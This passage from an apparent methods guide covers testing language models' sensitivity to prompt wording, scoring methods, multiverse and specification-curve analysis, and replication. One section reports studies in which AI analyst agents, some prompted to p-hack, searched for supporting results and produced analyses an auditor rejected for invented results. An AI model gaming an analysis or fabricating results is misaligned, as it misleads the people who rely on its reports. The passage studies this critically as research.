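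The same reanalysis tested whether each model's change in score was larger than sampling error. Three models did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. The other 21 showed no significant difference, including Phi-3.5-mini, whose score fell from 88.0% to 82.1%. With only 100 original questions, a test of this kind can easily miss a real drop of 6 points. The reanalysis also couldn't pair each original question with its own variants, because Mirzadeh and colleagues had published only total scores.

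A pattern across many models might be convincing even when the individual results are not. The reanalysis therefore applied the Wilcoxon test to two sets of seven models, chosen to be as unrelated as possible, and got p-values of 0.047 and 0.078. This evidence is weak, and the p-values probably overstate it, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions were slightly easier than their variants by chance, most of the models would do worse on the variants, just as Helm and Priebe's shoppers leaned the same way.

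Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, which gave them the result for every question. They used a mixed-effects model that let each template have its own difficulty, and bootstrapped whole templates. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, before correcting for the 20 tests. Their first analysis used a standard formula instead of the bootstrap and found ten. It makes sense that they found more than the earlier reanalysis did, because comparing questions from the same template removes much of the noise.

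They then repeated the test on those eight models with four other prompt formats, two in ordinary language and two that asked for code. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant in any of the four new formats. A study that used only the original format could not have shown this.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, so they required harder arithmetic. In one published template, the original problem had 62 toys, while the new versions had between 100 and 500. When the researchers controlled for the size of the numbers, the change in performance was no longer significant in four of the eight models. This doesn't prove that larger numbers caused the change in those models, since adding a variable can also make an estimate less precise. But the explanation is plausible, because according to the earlier reanalysis,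 the larger numbers in the toy problem could alone lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points. Changing the numbers in a way that makes the arithmetic harder is also not a superficial change.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found their largest effect when they instead added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. In one problem, they added that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. These drops are far too large for sampling error to explain.

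*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment in March with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where the original study was done, had not released the questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for the replication. On all 945 of the new questions, the drops were similar to the original ones. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. One rejected clause gave an item's price from the month before, €12, which could leave a reader unsure which price to use. On the approved questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

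A sample of 117 questions is too small to rule out a drop of a few points, and the filter may have kept the easiest clauses. But Claude Opus 4.6 also checked the clauses and approved 36% of them, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o did as well on the approved questions as the newer models did, so progress since 2024 cannot explain the small drops. More likely, many of the "irrelevant" clauses gave the models a reason to change their answers.

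## Checking that the scoring method does not create the effect

A tester who has matched the prompts and sampled enough wordings can still score the replies incorrectly. If a persona or a polite phrase changes how the model writes its answers, the scoring procedure may mark more of them wrong even though the model chose the same options.

### From reply to score

The simplest method is text matching. A program checks whether the reply starts with the expected answer, or searches for a pattern such as "Answer: B". This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it misses a reply such as "The second option is right".

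Probability ranking ignores the written reply and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, marking the question correct if the right option ranks highest. This always produces an answer, but it may not be the one the model would have written. For example, if the prompt asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option B", the most likely next token is "I", and ranking the letters A to D at that point means comparing tiny probabilities.

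In a forced choice, the tester restricts the reply to a fixed list of options, either by instruction or with software that blocks everything else. This makes the reply easy to score, but the model can no longer refuse or say that the answer depends on something.

The tester can also give a second model the question, the correct answer and the reply, and have it judge whether the reply matches the correct answer. The judge can handle unexpected phrasing, but it also makes mistakes.

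Text matching can mislead. In an invented example, a tester gives a model 100 questions with a plain prompt, then the same 100 questions with a prompt that tells it to chat like an old friend. Both prompts ask for a last line with "Answer:" and a letter.

| | Plain prompt | Chatty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the required format | 95 | 60 |
| Correct replies among these | 76 | 48 |
| Replies in any other format | 5 | 40 |
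| Correct replies among these, to a human reader | 4 | 32 |
| Score by text matching | 76% | 48% |
| Score by human reader | 80% | 80% |

The text-matching score fell by 28 points, far more than chance would explain, but the model answered 80 questions correctly both times, so the fall does not reflect a loss of ability. The chatty prompt only made the model stop using the format, which would matter to a company whose software reads the letter.

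Leaving out the unreadable replies gives the right result here, since 76 out of 95 and 48 out of 60 are both 80%. It would give the wrong result if the model dropped the format mainly on hard questions, because the remaining questions would be easier. A tester who can't read those replies can still calculate lower and upper limits on accuracy by counting them all as wrong, then all as right. The limits are 76% and 81% for the plain prompt, and 48% and 88% for the chatty one.

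### The evidence that formatting matters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only formatting details such as colons, spaces, capitals and the numbering of options. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, but spreads reached 76 points in Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. When they searched 320 formats with the larger LLaMA-2-70B, they found a spread of 88 points on one task. Using larger models or more worked examples did not eliminate the sensitivity to formatting.

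Those figures come from probability ranking. With text matching, the median spread was 12 to 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy also tended to be lower when fewer replies named a valid option, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.96. Some correlation is inevitable because an invalid reply can't be correct, but the pattern suggests that many low scores reflect a failure to answer in the expected form.

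The scoring method could even change which format looked better. In one task, the model had to say whether a passage contained a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Under probability ranking, accuracy was 4% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 83% without them. Under text matching, accuracy for the same two formats was 61% with the colons and 33% without them.

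DOVE, which has over 6,500 versions of each question, uses a third method, counting the option closest in meaning to the model's reply as its choice. Habba and colleagues still found large differences between versions. Adding five worked examples to the prompt consistently narrowed the range of scores. This would fit with format being part of the problem, since examples show a model how to answer, but examples also make the task clearer, which could explain the narrower range too.

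### How much comes from rigid scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring produces much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates per set. The multiple-choice templates differed in the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format. They scored five of the sets both conventionally and with a judge, usually Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

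On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under probability ranking ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.) The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

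A fixed rule can do as well as a judge if it is flexible enough. For mathematics problems, the conventional scorer used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

For the multiple-choice questions, however, the comparison changes both what is scored and how it is scored. Probability ranking uses the model's probabilities for the options, while the judge reads what the model wrote. The result is good evidence that the probabilities were a poor guide to the written answers, but it doesn't show how a strict text matcher would have scored those answers. It also doesn't show that the spreads Sclar and colleagues found were artefacts, since their study varied different prompt features.

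Some sensitivity remained when human readers checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions, and for 48% in a set of very hard science questions. Average accuracy can stay nearly constant despite these changes because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Hua and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds much better for average scores than for the answer to any particular question.

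*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) offers a related explanation, which is that some studies use prompts that barely describe the task. The paper finds that models given such prompts can often do the task internally but fail when they output the result, and that proper instructions raise accuracy and reduce the variation between prompts.

Evidence also suggests that stronger models remain sensitive to superficial changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded, on six multiple-choice tests. The most harmful change to the words, such as adding typing errors or deleting minor words, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Opus and 9.3 for GPT-5. The most harmful paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4 points for Opus but by 5.7 for GPT-5.

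These figures exaggerate the typical effect because they are based on the worst result in each group. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so, as they acknowledge, they can't separate the effect of the prompt from chance. Their results for typing errors don't contradict those of Hua and colleagues, who didn't test typing errors. The errors were also severe, with each word having a 50% chance of getting one. The result for GPT-5 and paraphrases is harder to reconcile with the claim that modern models are robust.

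### A test case: prompts about drugs

Doudkin (2025), in *LLMs on Drugs*, told GPT-5-mini that it was under the influence of a drug and asked it 100 ARC-Challenge questions for each drug. The model had to reply with "Answer:" followed by a letter, and the scoring program counted a reply with no letter as wrong. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

| Prompt | Correct | No readable answer | Correct among readable answers |
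|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45 | 21 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% |

Doudkin attributes the lower scores largely to broken answer formats, and the counts support this. If the alcohol prompt had reduced the number of readable answers to 40 but left the share of those that were correct at 57%, the score would have fallen from 45% to 23%, which is 22 of the 35 points lost. By the same calculation, the drop in readable answers accounts for roughly 65% to 80% of the loss with each of the four drugs.

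The rest of the loss is hard to interpret. Among the readable answers, only those to the alcohol prompt differ from the control by clearly more than chance would explain. The program also took the first option letter it found as the answer, so it could have scored a rambling reply that began "A funny thing about rocks" as option A.

The control condition also went wrong, with GPT-5-mini scoring only 45% on the sober prompt. Hua and colleagues measured 96% for the older GPT-4.1-mini on the same questions. A 300-token limit may have cut off many replies before they reached the answer letter. If all the unreadable replies had contained the right answer, the control would have scored 66% and the alcohol prompt 70%. The experiment therefore shows that these prompts disrupt the format of the replies, but not that they make the model worse at science.

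### Giving people the same changes

People also answer differently when their instructions change. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) made the same edits to the instructions given to five models and to human annotators, who rated how offensive a text was or named the emotion in it. They measured how far each edit shifted the distribution of answers, with 0 meaning no shift.

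Reversing the order of the labels in the offensiveness task shifted the models' answers by 0.18 to 0.48, while changing a conjunction shifted them by 0.03 to 0.10. People's answers shifted by 0.32 and 0.31, respectively. The human figures are high throughout, probably because only ten people answered each version, so two groups would differ by chance even with identical instructions. A second group given the original instructions would have shown how much of the 0.32 was due to chance.

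In a separate test, eight of 18 edits changed people's answers at the 0.05 level, when chance alone would produce about one. The eight include replacing the set of labels, which also had large effects on the models, and reversing the label order for offensiveness. The test assumes that all answers are independent, but each person rated 20 texts, so some of these results may be false positives. People seem less sensitive than models to label order and typing errors, but not immune. Changing the labels may also change the question, so it may be reasonable for a model to answer differently.

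Li and colleagues also handled unreadable replies differently from Doudkin. They discarded these replies and kept asking, up to 500 times, until they had 100 valid answers per text. This stops format errors from looking like changes of opinion, but the final distributions can't show whether an edit made unreadable replies more common.

### Detailed instructions

Human annotators usually work from a codebook, which defines each category and gives examples. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used three codebooks from experimental economics as prompts for four models, making about 703,000 requests. The models decided whether a message contained a promise, or how many steps of strategic reasoning it showed. Every prompt required the same structured output, so a program could read the label directly and format errors could have little effect on the scores.

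With the full codebooks, only two of 48 formatting changes significantly affected accuracy. With one-line category descriptions, 12 of 48 did, of which eight improved accuracy and four reduced it. Half of the 12 were in the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B. Content mattered far more than formatting, and the full codebook raised GPT 5.4's accuracy on one strategic-reasoning task from 47% to 81%.

Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to prompts is probably an artefact of vague instructions or small models. But they used a strict significance threshold (p < 0.001), so they may have missed effects of a few points. They also tested only messages that two human annotators had labelled the same way. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that a model's answers generally vary more between prompts on texts where people disagree, so leaving those texts out probably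 makes the models look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

### Checks to run

The tester should report the number of unreadable answers in every condition, with separate counts of refusals, cut-off replies and format errors. The plan for the politeness study counts refusals as wrong, so without these counts, a phrase that only made the model refuse less often would appear to make it more accurate.

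It also helps to save the full replies and score them in two ways, for example with a strict text matcher and a judge. If the effect appears under only one method, the tester can read the replies that the two methods score differently. The tester can also include both scores in a multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible version of a test.

For multiple-choice questions, the tester should shuffle the options or, better, run each question with the correct answer in every position. Otherwise a prompt that makes the model favour the first option will change its score. For example, if each question has four options and the correct answer comes first in 40% of the questions, a model that always picks the first option scores 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

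A judge should not know which condition a reply came from. Hua and colleagues showed their judge the question, the correct answer and the reply, but not the template. The reply can still reveal the condition, so the tester should also have people check some of the judge's decisions in each condition. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time with and without an expert persona, but the persona makes it sound more confident, and the judge accepts 15% of its wrong answers instead of 5%. The persona will appear to raise accuracy by 4 percentage points, because the judge accepts an extra 10% of the 40% of answers that are wrong.

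Finally, the tester can compare the model's forced-choice answers with its free-text answers. If "yes" and "no" are the only permitted answers, a name that moves the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51% changes the answer from "no" to "yes" at temperature zero. In free text, the model might have described the case as borderline under both names. If users will read free text, they may never see an effect that appears only in the forced choice.

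## Running every defensible version of the test

A tester with well-matched prompts, plenty of wordings and a reliable scoring method still has to make arbitrary decisions, such as which models to use and whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Even if the tester registers these decisions in advance, other sensible ones might have led to a different conclusion. In a multiverse analysis, the tester runs the study in every defensible way and reports all the results. Each complete set of decisions is called a specification.

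Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel introduced the method under this name in 2016. They re-examined a study that had linked women's political attitudes to a combination of fertility and relationship status. The original researchers had processed similar data differently in other papers, so Steegen's group tried those alternatives as well, in 120 to 210 specifications. Some researchers now run thousands or even billions, according to Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*

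A specification curve adds to a multiverse analysis a plot that ranks all the estimates and a single test of whether the whole set is compatible with no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues demonstrated it on two well-known studies of names. The figures below come from their 2015 working paper. They reached the same conclusions in their 2020 article, that one finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

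### Listing and running the specifications

In 2014 Kiju Jung, Sharon Shavitt and two colleagues reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. They suggested that people find these names less threatening and so take fewer precautions. Nine raters had scored the names for femininity. The key result was that femininity mattered more in storms that did more damage. Critics responded with four letters in the same journal, proposing other analyses in which the effect disappeared.

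Simonsohn and colleagues began by listing the main decisions behind the study, along with reasonable alternatives.

| Decision | Original study | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Which storms to include | All but the two deadliest | Drop none or one; also drop up to three of the most destructive |
| How to measure femininity | Rating from 1 to 11 | Male or female |
| Type of regression | Negative binomial, a model for counts | Ordinary regression on the logarithm of deaths |
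| What the hypothesis predicts | A larger effect in storms that do more damage | The same effect in all storms; a larger effect in storms with stronger winds |
| What to control for | Air pressure and damage | The year; the logarithm of damage |

They kept an alternative only if it fitted the hypothesis, was statistically valid and was not redundant. The logarithms of x + 1 and x + 1.1, for example, are so similar that the list needs only one of them. Combining the options gave 1,728 specifications. (The options in the supplement to *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) multiply to only 864, so anyone who wants to rebuild the exact set needs the code as well as the list.)

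They then ran all 1,728 versions and plotted the estimates from lowest to highest, marking under each one the decisions that produced it. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more deaths for a storm with a feminine name. Nearly all were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant.

The marks help readers see which decisions matter. For instance, negative estimates appeared only with an unusual combination of choices. Changing almost any arbitrary decision made the original result non-significant, even with the same storms and the same treatment of damage. Readers could therefore judge the finding without deciding which of the letter-writers was right. Simonsohn and colleagues remarked that the journal could have published nearly 1,700 such letters, and 37 replies defending the original finding.

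### Testing the whole curve

A count of 37 significant results is hard to interpret on its own because all the specifications use the same storms, so their results tend to be correlated. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the storms at random, keeping each storm's deaths, damage and date the same, so that any link between names and deaths would be due to chance. They made 500 of these shuffled datasets and ran all 1,728 specifications on each. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the datasets, which gives a joint p-value of 425/500, or 0.85. The real data therefore contained no more significant results than randomly assigned names usually produce.

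This test tolerates some faulty statistics. If one type of regression gives too many false positives, it will do so in the shuffled data too, so the comparison remains fair. The 2020 supplement includes a simulation that used a related resampling method. Five analyses each gave false positives more than 40% of the time, while the joint test did so about 5% of the time.

Shuffling assumes that any storm could have received any name, but until 1979 all the hurricanes had female names. (The supplement has this backwards.) If storms also became less deadly over the years, perhaps because of better warnings, female names would be associated with more deaths even if the names had no effect. Some of the specifications control for the year, but a stricter test would shuffle names only among storms from the same period.

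Shavitt defended the use of the older storms in a reply quoted by New Statesman (2014). She said that even female names differ in femininity, with Camille more feminine than Fern, and that the 54 hurricanes since 1979 were too few to give a significant result. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on the ratings being precise enough to separate one female name from another. When Simonsohn and colleagues had 32 new people rate the names, the new ratings correlated with the originals at 0.98 overall, but at 0.83 among female names and 0.67 among male ones. The ratings mostly reflected whether a name was male or female, and were less reliable for finer differences.

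### The hurricane and résumé studies side by side

The second study was Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment, in which White names drew more callbacks than Black names. The researchers used 18 names of each kind and usually answered a job advertisement with four invented résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower. A better résumé might have fewer gaps in employment, an extra certificate or a foreign language. They also concluded that a better résumé helped Black applicants less than White applicants.

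Simonsohn and colleagues tested both conclusions with the same 90 specifications, which combined two types of regression, three samples (everyone, men only and women only) and 15 ways of measuring a résumé's quality. They shuffled the applicants' names 500 times, as they had with the hurricanes. The table gives three summaries of each curve, with the joint p-value in brackets.

| | Feminine hurricanes kill more people | Black names get fewer callbacks | Black names gain less from a better résumé |
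|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 1,728 | 90 | 90 |
| Median estimate | 1.63 more deaths (0.459) | 3.1 points fewer callbacks (below 0.002) | 2.0 points less benefit (0.030) |
| Estimates in the predicted direction | 1,704 (0.156) | 90 (0.125) | 79 (0.13) |
| Significant and in the predicted direction | 37 (0.850) | 85 (below 0.002) | 13 (0.162) |

The callback gap is clearly robust. None of the 500 shuffles produced a median gap as large as 3.1 points or as many as 85 significant results. However, the 85 results are less varied than one might expect, because switching among 15 measures of résumé quality makes little difference to a gap between names. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that this set of specifications is better suited to the claim about quality. For the main claim, most of the variety comes from analysing men and women separately.

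The evidence on résumé quality is weak. Only 13 of the 90 specifications and one of the three joint tests were significant. The supplement also identifies an error in Bertrand and Mullainathan's original argument. They reported that quality made a significant difference for White names but not for Black names, without testing whether the two effects differed. In the specifications they used, the two effects didn't differ significantly.

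The hurricane result does not rule out a small effect of names on deaths. There were so few storms, and deaths varied so much between them, that an effect of one or two deaths per storm would be very hard to detect.

### Why 1,704 estimates can agree by chance

Even if names do nothing, 1,704 of 1,728 estimates can point the same way because they come from largely the same storms. If a few deadly hurricanes happened to get feminine names, nearly every specification will include those hurricanes and show the same accidental pattern. Such agreement would be extremely unlikely if each estimate came from a separate set of storms. If all 1,728 regressions were identical, their estimates would share a sign in every dataset.

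A simplified model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose names have no effect, the estimates follow a normal distribution, and every pair of estimates has the same correlation across shuffled datasets.

| Correlation between estimates | Chance that at least 1,704 of 1,728 share a sign |
|---|---|
| 0 | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 46% |

The p-value of 0.156 means that about 16% of the real shuffles were as lopsided as the original data, much as in the third row. Even the robust callback finding fails this test. All 90 estimates went in the predicted direction, but a quarter of the shuffles matched that result. Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, so the p-value is 0.125. When specifications share their data, agreement about direction is therefore weak evidence, and the size of the typical estimate is usually more informative.

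### Prompts as specifications

Prompt researchers make many of their arbitrary decisions, such as the wording and the model, before they have any data to analyse. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models*, which is about using models in place of human survey respondents, covers 252 configurations for just two psychological scales.

The hurricane specifications all used the same set of storms. In a multiverse of prompts, different scoring and analysis choices can reuse the same replies, but each new wording or model requires new ones, so the multiverse is partly a collection of new experiments. This requires more model runs, but the estimates share less of their chance variation, so agreement among them is stronger evidence.

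Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, adapted the specification curve to prompts and called the method Prompt Specification Curve Analysis. They also studied models that stand in for survey respondents, and asked whether the models reproduce the gap between Democrats and Republicans on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. Their multiverse had 2,592 cells, which varied the model (six in total), persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of worked examples. They report results for 600 specifications.

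The partisan gap was statistically significant on all three questions (p < 0.0001). It went in the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third. Crainic and colleagues used shuffled data to set a threshold of about 49% for this share, and all three shares exceeded it. A threshold near 50% makes sense if the specifications are almost independent, but it should be considerably higher if they share much of their chance variation, as the hurricane specifications did.

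The choice that affected answers most varied by topic. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variation in answers and the model for 6.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.008). On the other two topics, the model mattered most. As in the study by Haase and colleagues, these shares depend on which options the researchers included.

A persona's party ought to change a simulated voter's answers, so it is not a superficial feature, and a large gap between parties is easy to detect. More surprisingly, on the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large in the models as among real respondents. Nearly all the specifications got the direction right but typically exaggerated the difference. A multiverse can't reveal an error that all its specifications share, and researchers found this one only by comparing the models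 with people.

### A small multiverse for politeness

For the hypothetical study of whether polite phrases raise accuracy, a manageable multiverse might include six decisions with two options each.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Kind of phrase | Short ("please") or long ("I would be grateful if you could") |
| Position | Before or after the question |
| Model | A or B |
| Temperature | 0 or 1, if both services allow it |
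| Scoring | Strict text matching or a judge |
| Refusals | Count as wrong or leave out |

This gives 2⁶, or 64, specifications. The tester writes 20 short phrases and 20 long ones, divides 600 questions into 20 blocks of 30, and assigns one phrase of each length to each block. The first four decisions require 16 separate sets of replies. In each set, the model answers every question with and without the phrase, which makes 16 × 600 × 2, or 19,200, replies in total. The other two decisions only require scoring the same replies again.

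Each specification averages the results from 20 phrases, because these are only a sample of the many phrases the tester could have used. A single phrase therefore doesn't count as a specification. Neither does a comparison between polite and rude prompts, because it answers a different question.

To test the curve, the tester can adapt Helm and Priebe's permutation test, using the median of the 64 estimates as the test statistic. For each block, the tester flips a coin to decide whether to swap the "polite" and "neutral" labels, then applies that decision in all 64 specifications. This preserves the correlation between specifications in the real data. Flipping separately for each specification would destroy that correlation and make agreement among the 64 look like far stronger evidence than it is.

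The plot may be more useful than the p-value. Suppose the 32 specifications with strict text matching give gains of 2 to 4 percentage points, and the 32 with a judge give results between −1 and +1. The median is about 1.5 points, which is not typical of either group. These results would suggest that polite phrases make the model follow the answer format more often, with little sign that they help it choose the right answer.

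### Objections and replies

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of a multiverse. The first is criticism, which is what Steegen's group intended. If a result disappears under the researchers' own earlier methods, readers have good reason to doubt it. The second is persuasion. Rohrer herself used a specification curve to argue that birth order has little effect on personality traits such as risk-taking, and the argument worked because nearly all the specifications led to the same conclusion. The third is finding out what is true when nobody knows the best analysis, and they are much more cautious about this use.

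Poor specifications can hide a good result. Suppose 10 sound specifications all show a gain of 5 points, and the tester adds 30 more that use a program unable to read most of the replies. If those 30 show no effect, the median falls to zero. Shuffling doesn't help, because it only guards against false positives. Someone who wants a finding to disappear can therefore add insensitive tests to the multiverse.

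One remedy is to judge every option before seeing any results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, did this with AI agents for ten published studies in business and economics. One agent listed the possible choices, a second rejected the invalid ones, a third ran the rest and a fourth checked the work. For the main conclusions, 22% to 100% of the valid specifications had the same sign as the original result, but only 0% to 78% also remained significant. In three of the ten studies, the second agent had rejected the choice behind the published headline result. These figures depend on the agents' judgement. The second agent also chose the significance test, which was sometimes stricter than the original, so an effect may be real even where it lost significance.

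Multiverses can also mix answers to different questions. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute over teenagers' well-being in which two teams ran specification curves on the same three datasets. Orben and Przybylski found that digital technology had only a small association with well-being. Twenge and colleagues found a substantial negative association, but they looked specifically at girls and social media, so both teams could be right. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg reanalysed another multiverse, whose results had disagreed widely, and found that much of the variation came from models that no longer made sense once she had specified which quantity to estimate.

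The same thing can easily happen with prompts. A polite phrase might improve a model's arithmetic but worsen its medical advice, and an average over both would describe neither task. If a choice changes the question being tested, the tester should draw a separate curve for each option. Combining the options makes sense only if the stated goal is to estimate an average over them, with weights the tester can defend.

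Readers also tend to treat the share of specifications that support a claim as the probability that the claim is true. Rohrer and colleagues call this the "illusion of probability", a term from an earlier survey of multiverse plots. If a tester adds four more text matchers that work almost the same way as the first, the share changes even though there is almost no new evidence.

Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will draw up different lists of valid analyses, and say that no algorithm can draw up the list for them. They defend the curve on the grounds that it separates two kinds of disagreement. Two researchers may disagree about which analyses are valid, or they may agree about that but happen to have reported different results. More analysis can resolve only the second kind. They also argue that it is harder to select a whole family of results unnoticed than a single one. This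 seems right, though a tester can still leave out an inconvenient option and hope nobody asks about it.

Jessica Hullman, in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, doubts that people who can't agree on one analysis will find it easier to agree on a whole multiverse. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend a small set of the most important choices. They want the set preregistered because deciding which choices are important gives researchers another chance to be selective. They also recommend reporting the specifications that fail to run. In a multiverse of prompts, that would include any combination of model and wording that produces mostly refusals or unreadable answers.

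### When AI analysts choose the specifications

AI agents can now analyse a dataset from start to finish, so running hundreds of specifications takes little human work. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested how much the agents' conclusions depend on the model and on the persona in its prompt. They used agents based on four models and gave each agent a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The agents decided how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which statistical method to use.

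Each of the three hypotheses had its own dataset. One was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Of the 29 human teams that had already tested this, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The others were that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news have policy views that better match their stated ideology.

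Bertran and colleagues varied the agents' attitudes with five persona prompts. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. A fourth told the agent to look for supporting results within conventional practice, and a fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. The team ran 4,946 analyses, and a separate AI auditor rejected about a third for faults such as invented results.

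The agents reached opposite conclusions from the same data. On the television question, estimates ranged from negative to positive even among analyses that passed the audit. The share of agents that found support for a hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the p-hacking persona than with the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. The choice of model also made a substantial difference on the red-card and programming questions, but less on the television question.

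Because the persona told the agent to search for support, and the agent did, the gap of up to 66 points is not evidence that a superficial feature can overturn a conclusion. The prompts that merely called the hypothesis plausible or implausible are a fairer test of a superficial change, and they made only a modest difference. The audit removed 57% of the analyses by the p-hacking persona and 21% of those by the sceptical one, which narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models under test, so it may have missed some of the same errors as the analysts.

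Some disagreements of this kind come from ambiguous questions. Before their work on published studies, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large stock-market fund. When the agents estimated how trading volume had changed over time, the choice between measuring it in dollars and in number of shares explained 95% of the variation in their estimates. The two measures can change differently when the share price rises. Agents that chose the same measure produced very similar estimates.

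Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of the agents' answers. The spread shrank sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation, and the closer agreement did not make the answers more reliable. A tester who asks several agents to analyse an experiment should therefore keep them from seeing one another's work.

The mix of agents also affects the curve. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths (2026)* presents a curve of 4,392 specifications on immigration and support for welfare, which agents with different personas tried during their searches. The number of specifications on each side of zero partly depends on which ones the agents chose to try, so adding more agents with a sceptical persona could shift the balance without any change in the data.

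Agents can also test whether the details missing from a published method affect its result. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents one human team's documented method from the red-card study and let them fill in the missing details. The new estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the undocumented choices hardly mattered for that analysis. A tester could do the same with a prompt experiment by giving agents the written plan and checking whether they reach the same estimate. Bertran and colleagues also want anyone who uses an AI analyst to publish its exact prompts alongside the code and data, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether the agent was instructed to look for a particular answer.

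## Replicating, reading null results and reporting

Even a large multiverse is usually the work of one team using a few models over a few weeks. Other people still have to repeat the test, and what they learn depends on what they keep the same.

### Three kinds of repetition

The easiest replication reruns the same prompts on the same model. If the result changes by more than chance would explain, the original may have been a false positive, the two testers may have used different settings or code, or the company may have changed the model. A successful replication shows only that the effect of those prompts is real.

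A second tester can also write new wordings and try them on the same model. If the effect disappears, it was probably specific to the original wordings, or it varies so much between wordings that the original sample was misleading. This is the most useful kind of replication for a claim about politeness in general.

Running the same design on a new model tests whether the finding extends beyond the original model. If it doesn't, the original claim may still be true of the older model.

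A non-significant result doesn't by itself mean that a replication failed. In the earlier example, "Could you please" raised accuracy by 6 percentage points with a p-value of 0.049. If 6 points is the true effect, an identical rerun has only about a 50% chance of reaching significance. If the rerun gives a gain of 2 points, the two estimates differ by 4 points, but the standard error of that difference is 4.3 points, so they don't conflict.

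Morla and colleagues first tested hiring decisions in AgentFairBench on 12 invented applicants, then repeated part of the test with 12 new ones. With Fable, one of Anthropic's models, and the plainest prompt, scores differed significantly between the groups of names for the original applicants, but the difference was far from significant for the new ones. The direction of the differences was more consistent, with white men's names scoring lowest on average in seven of the eight combinations of model and applicant set.

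Because all the models saw the same applicants, Morla and colleagues count only the two sets as independent evidence. White men came last in both sets, which gives a p-value of 0.028, the chance that one particular group out of six would come last twice (1/6 × 1/6). But the researchers had not predicted which group would come last. The chance that the same group would come last in both sets, whichever group it was, is 1/6, or 0.17, so this replication is only weak support.

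### Why a finding about a model expires

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models, most of them daily, from July to November 2024. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far the embedding was from the average for the same question. Replies from models without internet access varied from day to day even at temperature zero. On 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, some models' replies shifted abruptly and did not shift back.

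Only the October shift has a known cause. The researchers had requested GPT-4o by its general name, and OpenAI switched that name to a newer version at about that time. They could have avoided the shift by requesting a dated version.

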